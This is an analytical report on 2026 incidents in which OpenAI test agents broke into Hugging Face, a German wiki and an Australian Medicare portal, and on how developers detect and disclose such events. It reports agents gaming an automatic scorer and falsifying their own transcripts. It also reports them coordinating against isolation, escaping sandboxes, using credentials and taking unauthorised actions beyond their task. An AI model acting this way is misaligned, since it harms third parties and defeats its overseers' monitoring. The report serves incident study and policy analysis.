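OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, as a customer that wanted to know whether the intruder had reached its data. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its staff yet suspected their own agents.

Two days later, a security tool raised an alert about the new activity in OpenAI's systems. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, but they had still seen no sign of a link to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face said that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack, and that its investigation had also turned up the address of an OpenAI server and the storage account the agents had used. The two companies were therefore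 probably investigating the same event.

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Neither company recognised the event alone, although OpenAI could probably have worked out the whole event from its own logs if someone had searched them in time. Hugging Face had the server address, but it is unclear when its investigators noticed it or whether they could tell that it belonged to OpenAI. The matching evidence had existed since 13 July at the latest, and comparing it would have been quick, but nobody had a reason to do so.

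Luck also played a part. According to OpenAI, the activity that triggered the 19 July alert was not part of the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI would not have had this lead. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack through the server address, but it is unclear how long that would have taken.

Attribution was still incomplete after the responsible company had been identified. OpenAI initially described the more capable of the two models involved as a pre-release model, but its technical report calls it an internal-only research model that the company never intended to release. On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also got into accounts on other services. It reported that it had shut down all work involving the affected family of models by 23 July, but then found another, little-used version, which it shut down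 on 29 July. If a government ordered a developer to switch off a dangerous model, the developer might therefore honestly confirm that it had done so and be wrong.

### When governments heard

The exact dates on which OpenAI told US and European authorities are not public.

On the American side, the best evidence is a single anonymous source, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026), who said OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before its public announcement. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reports that a White House official confirmed on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had been briefed, but it does not say when the briefing took place. The FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had disclosed the matter to federal authorities.

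The European Commission confirmed on 23 July that it had received a notification from OpenAI, but gave no details, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. A week later, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents before these became public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

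If these accounts are right, OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and quickly told both governments, before its announcement on 21 July. In that case, nearly all the lost time came before OpenAI recognised what its agents had done, so a shorter legal deadline for reporting would have made little difference.

There is little evidence for this quick notification, however. OpenAI's technical report gives the times of many events to the minute but does not mention contact with any government. In a letter to OpenAI on 2 September, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company's reply to his earlier questions had not named any agency it had shared information with.

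Some authorities knew about the damage before OpenAI knew it was the cause. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, but did not say which agencies it had contacted. Those agencies would have known that a swarm of AI agents had broken into an important company, but not that the agents' developer could stop the test.

Members of Congress seem to have had little more information than the public. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), draws on OpenAI's blog and news reports.

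Despite early notice, the Commission considered the companies' voluntary information insufficient and demanded more about security, outside evaluations and monitoring, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which cites Euronews. The EU AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic by 17 October, according to the Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A California official said the hack fell below the state's threshold for requiring OpenAI to report it, according to Mission Local, while Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers it reportable in the EU.

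### Three outside researchers at OpenAI

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called on 25 July for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI had told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a technical report once it finished its review. It did not release the logs, but it let three outside researchers examine some of them. Two came from METR, which studies the abilities and behaviour of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

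Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the published report except the basic terms of the work. The researchers could not run the main model, which OpenAI had also withdrawn from its own researchers, and had to request data rather than search OpenAI's systems themselves. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

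They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI describes agents that tried to steal the answers to their test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, because many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. Hugging Face could hardly have learned this from its own logs, since the best evidence was in the agents' written reasoning.

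In about 7 percent of the transcripts, which record each agent's reasoning and actions, the agents had falsified the record to show a different command from the one they ran. The researchers found only small trials of this kind, although at least 20 percent of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering, according to the web version of the report by Wijk and colleagues. Whenever the agents wrote about their reasons, they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different copies of the records.

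Under any law that gives a government access to logs, an honest company could hand over everything it has and still pass on false entries, because the agents under investigation had been able to alter their own records. Investigators would need independent records to check the company's logs against, and the victim's logs are an obvious choice.

Casar objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the records to the public. He also pointed out that the dates covered left out the agents' messages in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The objection is serious because OpenAI still had time in May and June to prevent the break-in. The terms also excluded OpenAI's own investigation, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. As a result, the account of who at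 OpenAI knew what before the intrusion still depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own statements.

The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so nobody could read them all in six days. Wijk and colleagues gave much of the reading to AI assistants based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The assistants made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The researchers could not rule out that the assistants had deliberately misled them.

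They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their decisions while they edited the report and negotiated redactions. They stand by their conclusions.

Additional visits led the researchers to expand and revise their report significantly. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out gaps, it provided a broader set of 1,196. The researchers then took 100 messages at random, tried to find the agent that had written each one, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

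The investigators' report came out on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. In an emergency, a government might have to rely on what investigators could learn in a two-day first visit, from records the company had chosen.

### What public traces showed on DseWiki

In another case, outsiders could investigate without an invitation. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki written by software developers, to store results, exchange links and answers, and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to get round their own restrictions and exploit security flaws in the site.

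Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, documented the agents' activity from traces left on the site. They counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the researchers discovered the activity before either OpenAI or the EU AI Office did.

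The wiki activity happened in the same weeks as the agents' early messages inside OpenAI. Nothing published so far connects the two, but the behaviour was much the same. Someone who read the wiki in June could have seen agent behaviour that the people in charge of incident response at OpenAI still did not understand in early July.

But the case became news only in early September, about two months after the last edits. By 7 September the Commission had confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI, but it refused to say when the report arrived. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI told the Commission before or after the researchers published their findings. OpenAI has since decided to develop standards for when and how to disclose such events, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026).

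The researchers had an advantage that Hugging Face lacked, because the agents said whose they were. Anyone can write a false name on a public website, so this is weak evidence by itself, but OpenAI's report to the Commission makes the attribution much more convincing. A hostile user would have good reason to make agents leave no name or a competitor's name.

### How far outsiders can replace the developer

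In both cases, outsiders noticed the problem before OpenAI understood its own part in it. A government that relied only on developers would have learned of the damage at Hugging Face later and might never have heard about the wiki. Reports from victims and researchers are therefore worth collecting in one place and comparing with developers' reports. An agency that had both Hugging Face's evidence and OpenAI's findings of 5 July might have connected them before 20 July, but only if OpenAI had reported what then looked like an internal software problem.

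Outsiders are much less useful for deciding what to do next. In the first hours of a crisis, ministers would need to know whether the agents were still running, who could stop them and where else they had been. Hugging Face could answer these questions only for its own systems. OpenAI identified the accounts on other services and found the last version of the model that was still running.

To recognise an incident, outsiders also need it to leave some trace outside the company. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all concerned activity in OpenAI's own network. If the agents had never reached Hugging Face, OpenAI could have kept all three to itself.

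## Why a company may stay silent or report late

A well-known argument in economics implies that a company gains nothing by hiding an incident, because outsiders assume the worst about any company that stays silent. The argument fails for most AI incidents because it depends on a condition that they don't meet, though governments could partly bring that condition about.

### Why silence should not last

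In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. A buyer who sees an unlabelled box should assume it is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have written "at least three" on it. For the same reason, a label of "at least six" means exactly six. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even without competitors.

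The same reasoning applies to three AI companies. Suppose A, B and C have safety scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, where 1 is the safest. Each company knows its own score. Outsiders know the three scores but not which company has which, so they treat every silent company as average.

- If all three keep quiet, outsiders credit each with 0.57. A can do better by publishing its 0.9, so it does.
- The average of the two silent companies is now 0.4. B publishes its 0.6.
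- Only C is still silent, so everyone knows that its score is 0.2.

Economists call this process "unravelling". C may as well publish its score too, since its silence no longer hides anything.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman facing a buyer, and suggests that such models also fit a regulated firm facing a regulator. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any facts the salesman withholds are very unfavourable. Milgrom states that this requires the buyer to be able to check the statement "I have reported everything I know".

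Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one reported. A regulator with a small technical staff is in a similar position when it asks for a summary and lets the company decide what to include. Scepticism keeps the regulator from thinking too well of the company, but it helps little in an emergency, when officials need to know which system is running and where.

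### When outsiders cannot tell whether a company has looked

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers hold back some facts because investors cannot be sure the managers have them. The argument concerns facts such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the idea further.

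In a simple version, a company's safety, x, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability q, the company has investigated and knows x. Otherwise it doesn't know x and has nothing to report. A company that knows x can publish it truthfully or keep quiet. Outsiders assume every silent company has the average safety of silent companies, t, so a company that knows x keeps quiet if x is below t.

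Two groups are silent. The companies that never looked make up a share 1−q of all companies and have an average safety of 1/2. The companies that looked and found a result below t make up a share qt and have an average safety of t/2. The average for both groups together is

t = [(1−q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1−q) + qt]

and solving this for t gives

t = √(1−q) / (1 + √(1−q)).

If half of the companies have looked (q = 0.5), 41 percent of those keep quiet (t = 0.41). If 90 percent have looked (q = 0.9), 24 percent of those keep quiet (t = 0.24). If all of them have looked, none keeps quiet (t = 0), as in the example of the boxes of apples.

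Among companies that have checked their safety, the ones that stay silent are always the least safe, and a government most needs to hear from them. When half of all companies have checked (q = 0.5), the silent ones that checked have an average safety of only 0.21, but outsiders estimate it at 0.41 because they can't tell them apart from companies that never checked. About 29 percent of silent companies are then hiding a bad result. At q = 0.9 the figure is 68 percent, so silence is more suspicious, but outsiders still can't tell which companies are hiding something.

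The model can also explain why a company reports late, if q, the chance outsiders give that the company has looked, rises with time. A company with a safety of 0.3 stays silent when q is 50 percent and reports once q passes about 82 percent, even though nothing about the incident has changed. This is only a rough picture, because a company that expected to have to report later might report at once.

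For an AI incident, q is the chance that a company has searched the relevant logs and understood them. In June 2026, hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have estimated q. By late July, the public knew that OpenAI was investigating the Hugging Face intrusion, so continued silence about it would have looked very bad. Silence about other events still meant little, because outsiders did not know which other logs the company had read.

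A government could raise q directly by requiring developers to state which logs they have searched, over what period and for what behaviour. Such a statement would reveal few commercial secrets and would be more credible to a government than to customers. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) assume that a private auditor cannot certify that a firm does not know something, but note that the state can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas.

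The theory also assumes that outsiders can treat a silent company worse. Buyers do this by paying less, and a government needs an equivalent, such as withholding a contract or restricting a model's release. The US government showed in June that it can do this. But a small country that buys access to American models has much less leverage, so a company loses little if officials there think badly of its silence.

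### How a duty to report can discourage looking

A company required to report what it finds can avoid having anything to report by not looking.

Economists have reached different conclusions about mandatory disclosure. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that requiring sellers to disclose information is desirable, partly because people spend too much on acquiring information when they are free to keep it quiet. A later model by Polinsky and Shavell is less favourable to mandates. Each firm decides whether to pay to learn how dangerous its product is, and firms do so more often under voluntary disclosure because they have more to gain from looking if they can suppress a bad result. They found that either system could be better for society, but could not find a simple rule for when each one is.

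Their case for voluntary disclosure is weaker for AI incidents, because a government preparing for a crisis mainly needs bad news. In the model, the extra searching benefits the public only because firms find and publish more good news, and they still suppress the bad. However, the model leaves out that a company can also repair the faults it finds, which is a large benefit for AI systems even if no one else hears about the faults.

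A small calculation brings this in. Let p be the chance that a search finds an incident, B the company's gain from fixing the problem, L the cost of reporting it, and c the cost of the search. A company that intends to obey a reporting duty searches only if

p(B − L) > c.

Suppose that p is 0.1, B is 50 and c is 1. If the cost of reporting, L, is 30, the expected gain from searching is 0.1 × (50 − 30) = 2. This is more than c, so the company searches. If L is 45, the expected gain is 0.1 × (50 − 45) = 0.5, which is less than c, so the company does not search. It stops searching once L reaches 40, where the expected gain equals c. If the company were allowed to stay silent, it could leave out L, and the expected gain would be 0.1 × 50 = 5.

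At a reporting cost of 45, the duty therefore leaves the company unaware of the fault, which stays in the system. Without the duty, the company would have found and fixed it. The government gets no report in either case.

Lawmakers can lower L, for example by legally protecting candid reports. They can also require companies to search, so that companies no longer decide whether to do it. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be best if governments could perfectly control how much firms investigate, but regulators know too little to do that. US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test resistance to a flame but not the toxicity of the smoke. A rule on searching agents' logs would have similar gaps. Before May 2026, few regulators would have thought to require a search for agents leaving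 notes for one another on an internal software service.

A company also has more reason to look for incidents if outsiders might find them anyway. Suppose an incident the company misses has a 1 in 5 chance of becoming public, which would cost it 60. Not looking then has an expected cost of 12 per incident. Even with a reporting cost of 45, the gain from searching is 0.1 × (5 + 12) = 1.7, so the company looks. Independent researchers and well-equipped victims are therefore useful even when they find nothing, because the prospect of their looking encourages the company to look first.

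The value of a search also depends on p, the chance of finding something. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.3, a search is worth 1.5 even at the high reporting cost. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, a developer could believe that its logs contained little of interest. That was hard to believe afterwards, which may be partly why OpenAI and Anthropic both searched old records.

### The practical motives, and how long each can justify silence

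In practice L has many parts. One is *liability*, since a written report can help a victim sue. That risk is a good reason for lawmakers to settle how courts may use such reports, but not a good reason for a company to keep an incident from the authorities. The type of liability also matters. Polinsky and Shavell's results don't change under negligence rules, where a company pays only if it was careless. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm however careful it was. If customers can take precautions, it then has a motive to publish even bad news, because their precautions reduce the harm it has to pay for. By the same logic, an AI developer liable for everything its agents did would want other websites to replace stolen credentials as quickly as possible.

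Companies also fear that the government they report to will punish them. Timothy Laseter of the Darden School of Business told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities for fear that a report would automatically bring punitive action or an unwarranted shutdown. This fear is reasonable, because the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June without publishing its evidence. A company that does not know what officials will do with a report cannot estimate L, and a cautious one will assume it is high. Officials who promised never to shut anything down would give up the main power they might need in a crisis, but they can promise to treat an honest report better than a concealed incident.

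Rivals might learn from a detailed report what a company's unreleased models can do or how it trains them, and the company may reasonably keep such details from the public for years. But the facts that ministers need in the first hours, such as whether the agents are still running and which accounts they have used, have little commercial value. A listed company should also avoid moving its share price with a claim that it has to withdraw the next day, so it can be sensible to delay a public announcement by a few days. A confidential message to an agency, however, doesn't affect the share price unless someone leaks it.

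*Security secrets* can justify keeping part of a report from the public until the flaw is repaired. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days before they publish. The maker and any agency that can protect others should still be told at once. On 6 July, for example, OpenAI warned the company that makes its internal software service.

*Lawyers' control of an investigation* can delay a report without anyone deciding to hide anything. In the US, the law usually keeps confidential what employees tell a company's lawyers in order to get legal advice, along with much of what the lawyers write to prepare for a lawsuit. A company that expects to end up in court therefore has good reason to put lawyers in charge, and engineers may then wait for approval before they write down or share their conclusions. The company can waive this protection, which does not cover the underlying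 facts, such as which server an agent entered and when. It is unclear how much of the delay in any of the 2026 cases came from lawyers.

Protecting a *release date* is the hardest motive to defend. A company that delays a warning to protect a launch benefits commercially while leaving other people exposed to a danger they do not know about. Once someone outside the company is at risk, even a short delay for this reason is not legitimate.

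A company may delay a report because it *wishes to verify first*. This is the most respectable motive and the one companies admit most readily. A false alarm could lead a government to shut down the wrong system or accuse the wrong company. OpenAI says it contacts an affected organisation once it is confident, a standard that makes sense for a final account of who did what but is too strict for a warning. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July missed the true explanation but was still useful, because the company separated what it knew from what it was guessing.

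OpenAI plans to pause work if staff cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. An alert serious enough to stop the company's own research also justifies sending the government a short confidential notice the same day, marked as provisional, even if the full explanation takes weeks.

Most of the legitimate motives for silence or delay, then, concern what a company tells the public. They justify much less delay in telling a government that can keep the information secret, though a company may reasonably doubt whether a particular government can do so, especially a foreign one.

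### Staff warnings at OpenAI

Outsiders rarely see these motives at work inside a company, but The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (2026) describes one case. Months before the Hugging Face intrusion, two employees e-mailed senior executives with concerns about poor monitoring of the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. Staff also said that managers dismissed their concerns about the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, or acted on them too slowly.

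The reporters saw some of the messages, so the warnings are well documented, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the employees, who spoke anonymously. The newspaper also acknowledges that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, but recognises "a need to move faster". Better monitoring might not have stopped the agents, since staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June.

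The e-mails are evidence about searching for incidents more than about reporting them. The executives had no incident to conceal yet. They were deciding how much effort to put into detecting one, and were reportedly concerned about the time it would take. In the calculation above, a search worth 2 makes sense if it costs 1. If the search also delays a release, and this raises its cost to 3, the company skips it, however strict the reporting deadline is.

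People outside the company also had trouble getting through. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems with the help of an Anthropic model. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy risks, reported a flaw that could expose a user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Its analyst Patrick Wardle said the report stalled in the official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. OpenAI paid $500 for the report. These were ordinary software flaws, and OpenAI says it acted on them immediately. But if reports of ordinary flaws are slow to get through, a warning that the company's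 agents are on someone else's website may be delayed too.

OpenAI had become more cautious by late September. It paused training of its most advanced models after new safeguards failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns its researchers had raised, according to The New York Times. In the spring, the company had apparently put a release date ahead of staff warnings. The obvious difference is that a serious incident had since become public, which made ignoring a warning much riskier for the company.

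### What companies tell their investors

US securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about important risks and events, so their filings are a good place to check how readily they disclose AI incidents. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously? (2025)* analyzed more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4 percent of companies in 2020 to more than 43 percent in 2024. Many of these mentions were generic or gave few details about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

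In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked whether companies' reports mentioned actual AI incidents. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports, and matched 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the US. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for more than three quarters of the 307. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

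| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A description that identified the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often barely relevant, and it matched both the technology involved and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. The few substantive disclosures mostly concerned incidents that had already affected the company's accounts or led to formal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving unit, Cruise.

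The count seems reliable. The researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents without a substantive disclosure and found nothing the keyword search had missed. Changing the time window or leaving out the companies with the most incidents had little effect on the result. They found no sign that companies disclosed severe incidents more often, but with only seven substantive disclosures, the study could have missed even a large difference.

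Every incident in the sample was already public, so the results do not show that companies hid 300 incidents, and a company had little to gain from repeating one to investors. The law requires companies to disclose facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and a chatbot's embarrassing mistake may not qualify at a company the size of Alphabet. Chincholikar and Chawla state that their results do not imply that any company broke the law. The database also leaves out failures that companies dealt with internally and never made public, which matter most here. The study excluded 243 incidents at private companies, presumably including those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

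The study is more useful as a warning about how to write a reporting duty. If companies have to report only what matters financially, they can comply fully and still leave out nearly everything a safety agency would want to know. For example, they would almost never report a near-miss, because it costs them nothing.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic published anyway

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents, although the theory and the filings suggest that developers will volunteer little. OpenAI published a detailed technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, on 26 August according to Sözcü's *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi*, and let outside researchers examine some of its logs. The report describes how an agent found 14 credentials that could give access to Hugging Face and shared them with other agents. Anthropic disclosed its incidents after reviewing its records.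 It is unclear whether any law required either company to report. Even if European law required OpenAI to notify the EU AI Office, it probably did not require the company to tell the public that its on-call staff had advised against stopping the test.

The risk of exposure is a good explanation for OpenAI's first announcement. By 20 July Hugging Face had the address of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI could not expect its part in the attack to stay secret for long. Jung and Kwon suggest that after investors have learned of bad news from another source, managers may speak to show that it is less bad than people fear. An account of agents trying to beat a test is alarming, but less alarming than an unexplained swarm that might belong to a hostile state.

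Exposure does not explain why the report five weeks later was so long and candid. By then Hugging Face's chief executive, members of Congress and the European Commission had all asked for more information. Buie-Moltz describes two bills on advanced AI that members of Congress introduced two days after the first announcement, one of which would give federal officials emergency powers to intervene in AI systems. A company that expects new rules has good reason to look cooperative while lawmakers are writing them. OpenAI also had to assume that its staff might talk. When employees show their e-mails to reporters, a company has less to gain from staying silent, because it can no longer be sure the information will stay secret.

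Rivals' disclosures may have added to the pressure. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how other banks made similar announcements after Citibank reported defaults on its loans to developing countries. Something similar happened after a waste-disposal company announced a write-off. In 2026 OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all revealed that their models had escaped test environments and attacked other systems. Once one developer has found such events in its logs, people will assume that the others have checked theirs, so q rises for the whole industry and staying silent becomes harder. However, the companies would have made the same series of announcements if each had simply started looking after July and reported what it found. Public information does not distinguish between these explanations.

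Both companies may also have disclosed simply because people there thought others needed to know. The best test of this would be an incident that no outsider could have discovered. In September OpenAI disclosed that a review of old records had found further cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time. Outsiders might never have found these, so the disclosure counts in the company's favour. But OpenAI had already said it was conducting an extensive review, and after that an announcement that it had found nothing would have been hard to believe. A developer that has never announced a review is under much less pressure to disclose, and an outsider cannot tell whether it has had no incidents, has not looked for them, or has found some and kept quiet.

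## How long governments waited to learn of incidents

The best-documented delay so far comes from Australia, where OpenAI searched its old records and found a break-in at a government health portal that no Australian agency had noticed. On 23 November 2026, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to build a chronology that follows the warning after it reached the government, which outsiders can rarely do.

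### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental internal-only model that lacked some of the safeguards of its public products. One of its tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI meant the model to use published statistics. The company said in a statement of 28 September, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), that the model had difficulty finding the figure and took unauthorised actions.

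The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Some accounts give the date as 18 June, probably because of the time difference with the US. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance, and researchers use this portal to look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read internal files and source code and wrote files to the server, apparently all to find the same spending figure.

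OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached any patient's records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said that it had not been strongly protected and had since become public, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

Nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed the intrusion. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face affair in July had led the company to check for other organisations its agents had affected, by searching what it described as billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August.

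On 1 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in person. They did not discuss the intrusion, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it by then. If he did not, the security team had written down its finding at least 20 days earlier without it reaching the person best placed to pass it on.

OpenAI finally sent an e-mail at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, to an address the public can use to report security problems. The five-paragraph message described a "security vulnerability", disclosed that an OpenAI model had used it to read internal files, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Guardian Australia's source said that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI to write parts of the message and that people had checked the final version.

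Services Australia's staff check that inbox once a day. They found the e-mail at 2.12 p.m. on Friday, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began to assess how urgent it was. On Monday 14 September, they started checking whether the flaw was real. Garrett McDonald, the chief information security officer, told the agency's other technology executives about "a potential vulnerability", and work on strengthening the system began. The team confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

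The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on about 19 September, nine days after the e-mail. Gallagher said the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese phoned Altman and made the matter public on 24 September. The tabled messages show that government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce it first.

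### Where the 92 days went

The dates give a figure for each of the three delays.

- Detection took up to 54 days, from 19 June to 12 August.
- Notification took at least 29 days, from 12 August to 10 September.
- Uptake took 9 days, from 10 September to about 19 September.

Together they make 92 days. The public waited another five.

The split between the first two figures is uncertain, because 12 August is only the latest date by which OpenAI had recorded the incident. OpenAI has said it learned of the breach in August. If that was on 1 August, detection took 43 days and notification took 40. The company's statement refers to mid-August, so the split is probably closer to 54 and 29. Either way, OpenAI's two delays account for 83 of the 92 days.

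These estimates of what different remedies would have achieved take 12 August as the date of recognition. A rule requiring OpenAI to report within three days would have cut the total wait from 92 days to 66. A government contact who answered at once and could ring the prime minister's office would have cut it to 83. Monitoring that caught the agent on the day would have cut it to 38, even if everyone had then behaved as they did.

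The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. Albanese had good reason to complain about how long OpenAI stayed silent and its use of a public mailbox, but the mailbox explains only part of those nine days. Staff did not read the e-mail for a day and a half. They then took about three and a half days, including a weekend, to confirm the flaw, and the national bodies learned of the incident about four days after that. By then the agency knew that the flaw was real and that an AI company had reported that one of its models had used it.

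The wording of the e-mail may have contributed to the delay. A security team that receives a vulnerability report normally checks whether the vulnerability exists, repairs it and thanks the sender. It has no reason to tell the head of government. A message headed "one of our AI agents broke into your server" would have been harder to treat as routine, though the body of the e-mail did include this information.

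Nine days is also only how long the information took to reach one group of decision-makers. McDonald and the agency's other technology executives, who had the power to secure a single server, knew by 14 September. The people who could decide whether to warn other agencies, call the company's chief executive or ask other governments what they had seen did not know until about 19 September. In an AI crisis, a government could not wait to finish the first kind of decision before making the second.

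OpenAI and Services Australia both chose to make sure before telling anyone more senior or outside the organization. Each could defend this as being careful. The second check began only after the first had taken a month.

The delay was more serious than the low sensitivity of the data suggests, because the flaw stayed open throughout and anyone else who found it could have used it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected vulnerability and that AI has cut this to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This is a minister's round figure, but if it is roughly right, OpenAI's 29 days were about 70 times as long as attackers would need, and the e-mail sat unread for more than three times as long as they would need. There is no public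 sign that anyone else got in.

### The first accounts were wrong

The warning was slow, and OpenAI later changed part of its account. The e-mail of 10 September said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open computer systems. Eighteen days later, the company's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI has not publicly explained the change. Whether credentials were stolen is one of the most important facts about an intrusion for the people defending a network, because they have to replace stolen credentials before someone uses them elsewhere.

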